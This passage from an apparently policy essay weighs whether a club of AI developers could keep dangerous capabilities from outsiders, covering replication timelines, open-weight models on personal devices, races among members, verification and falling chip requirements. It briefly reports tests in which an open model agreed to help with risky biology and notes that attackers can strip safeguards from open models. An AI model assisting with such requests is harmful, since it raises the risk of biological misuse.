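Even if a model were kept perfectly secret, outsiders would eventually train their own version. A group with $1 million would need 1.8 to 4.2 years to match a $100 million model, but a government or company with $50 million would need only three to eight months. If that richer outsider published its model, the poorer group would have it the same day. Keeping the model from terrorists therefore depends on an agreement with every developer that could afford to train an equivalent, including Chinese companies. Governments could use the delay to adapt.

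### A public model that runs on ordinary devices

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) describes some open-weight models as small enough to run on a personal device. If the dangerous model is one of these, T is zero and no club can lengthen it.

Inspections, chip locks and even an international monopoly on advanced chips also fail when AI can run on ordinary computers, because users already own the hardware and nobody knows whose computers to examine.

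In theory, governments could search everybody's computers. Toner notes that some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to technological risks. Such surveillance would probably still miss a laptop kept offline, and it might be more dangerous than many of the models.

In June 2026, Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interpreted a warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies as an admission that nobody can now limit powerful hacking AI to well-meaning users. This interpretation goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the strongest open models still trail the closed ones and need a server, though a criminal can rent one.

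It is less clear whether denial has already failed for pathogens. The Next Web reported tests in which GLM-5.2 agreed to help with risky biology, but the model may still be unable to help a novice complete the laboratory work.

Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, arguing that China will otherwise dominate their use worldwide. Safer models could reduce accidents and careless misuse, but they would do much less to stop a determined attacker, who can choose an older model or remove the safeguards.

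The remaining option is the defences described earlier, and they may fail too. Toner doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new kinds of misuse appear within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

### A race inside the club

Even if nothing leaked and no outsider could build an advanced model, the club's own members could still cause a disaster by cutting corners to get ahead of each other.

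To take another invented figure, suppose each developer of advanced AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, independently of the others. With ten developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years is 87%. A club that reduced the number of developers to two would lower this to 33%, which is still far too high. But if each developer's yearly risk started at 1% and then halved every year, the two members' total risk would be only about 4%, however long they continued. This example shows why Emery-Xu and colleagues care so much about whether risks decline. A club may be enough if they do, but otherwise limiting the number of developers only postpones the catastrophe.

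In the second situation the club needs to verify what its own members are doing. A member that wants to slow down has to know that its rivals in the club are slowing down too, and locks on outsiders' chips don't provide that information. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors could check. The auditors would at least know which sites to inspect, because a club has few members and their largest data centres are hard to hide.

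Discovering a violation afterwards might not be enough. States usually keep agreements partly because they expect retaliation if they cheat. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that one violation involving a transformative technology might make the violator too powerful for anyone to retaliate against. Verification therefore has to work before any member is close to having a system worth cheating for.

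A club could early on adopt a modest rule from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which each side promised not to use deliberate concealment to obstruct the other's satellites and similar methods of checking compliance. Applied to large data centres, the rule would help members find the chips without sending inspectors into buildings. It would not help them learn what the chips were being used for, so limits on training would still need inspections or technical checks at the site.

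Verification could fail if the United States or China refused it, or if a member made its decisive discovery on a small cluster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also worry that caps could make a race worse by stopping any one developer from getting so far ahead that nobody has much reason to cut corners. But such a lead looks unlikely while free models are only months behind.

### How the answers compare

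| Danger | Would a club be enough? | What else is needed | By when | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs thousands of chips | Largely, if it can withhold chips | Monitoring of large clusters, including rented ones | Before the task fits on about 100 chips | A chip maker outside the club supplies outsiders |
| One copy on a server, weights secret | For a few years at best | Checks on security, publication and customers | Before training ends | A leak, or an outsider trains an equivalent |
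| Runs on ordinary devices, already public | No | No form of denial works; only defences remain | Before publication, so it is too late for denial | Defences may be too slow or too weak |
| Racing between members | Only if risks fall as AI improves | Verification of the members' own development | Before cheating could be decisive | A member refuses, or makes its breakthrough on a small scale |

The same ability can move down the first three rows as it needs fewer chips. If a task needs 1,600 chips today and the number falls to a third each year, it will run on a single eight-chip server in 4.8 years. If the number fell 13-fold each year, that would take about two years. A club that began by monitoring large data centres would then have to keep a model file secret, and it could no longer withhold the ability if a developer had published an equally capable model.

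This is a problem for plans that rely on new hardware. Chips with built-in locks would take at least five and a half years to become common, by the estimate given earlier. If engineers began designing the locks now against a danger that needs 1,600 chips, that danger would fit on one server before the locked chips were common. The locks could still be useful against later dangers, which may start out more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of any given level of performance fell.
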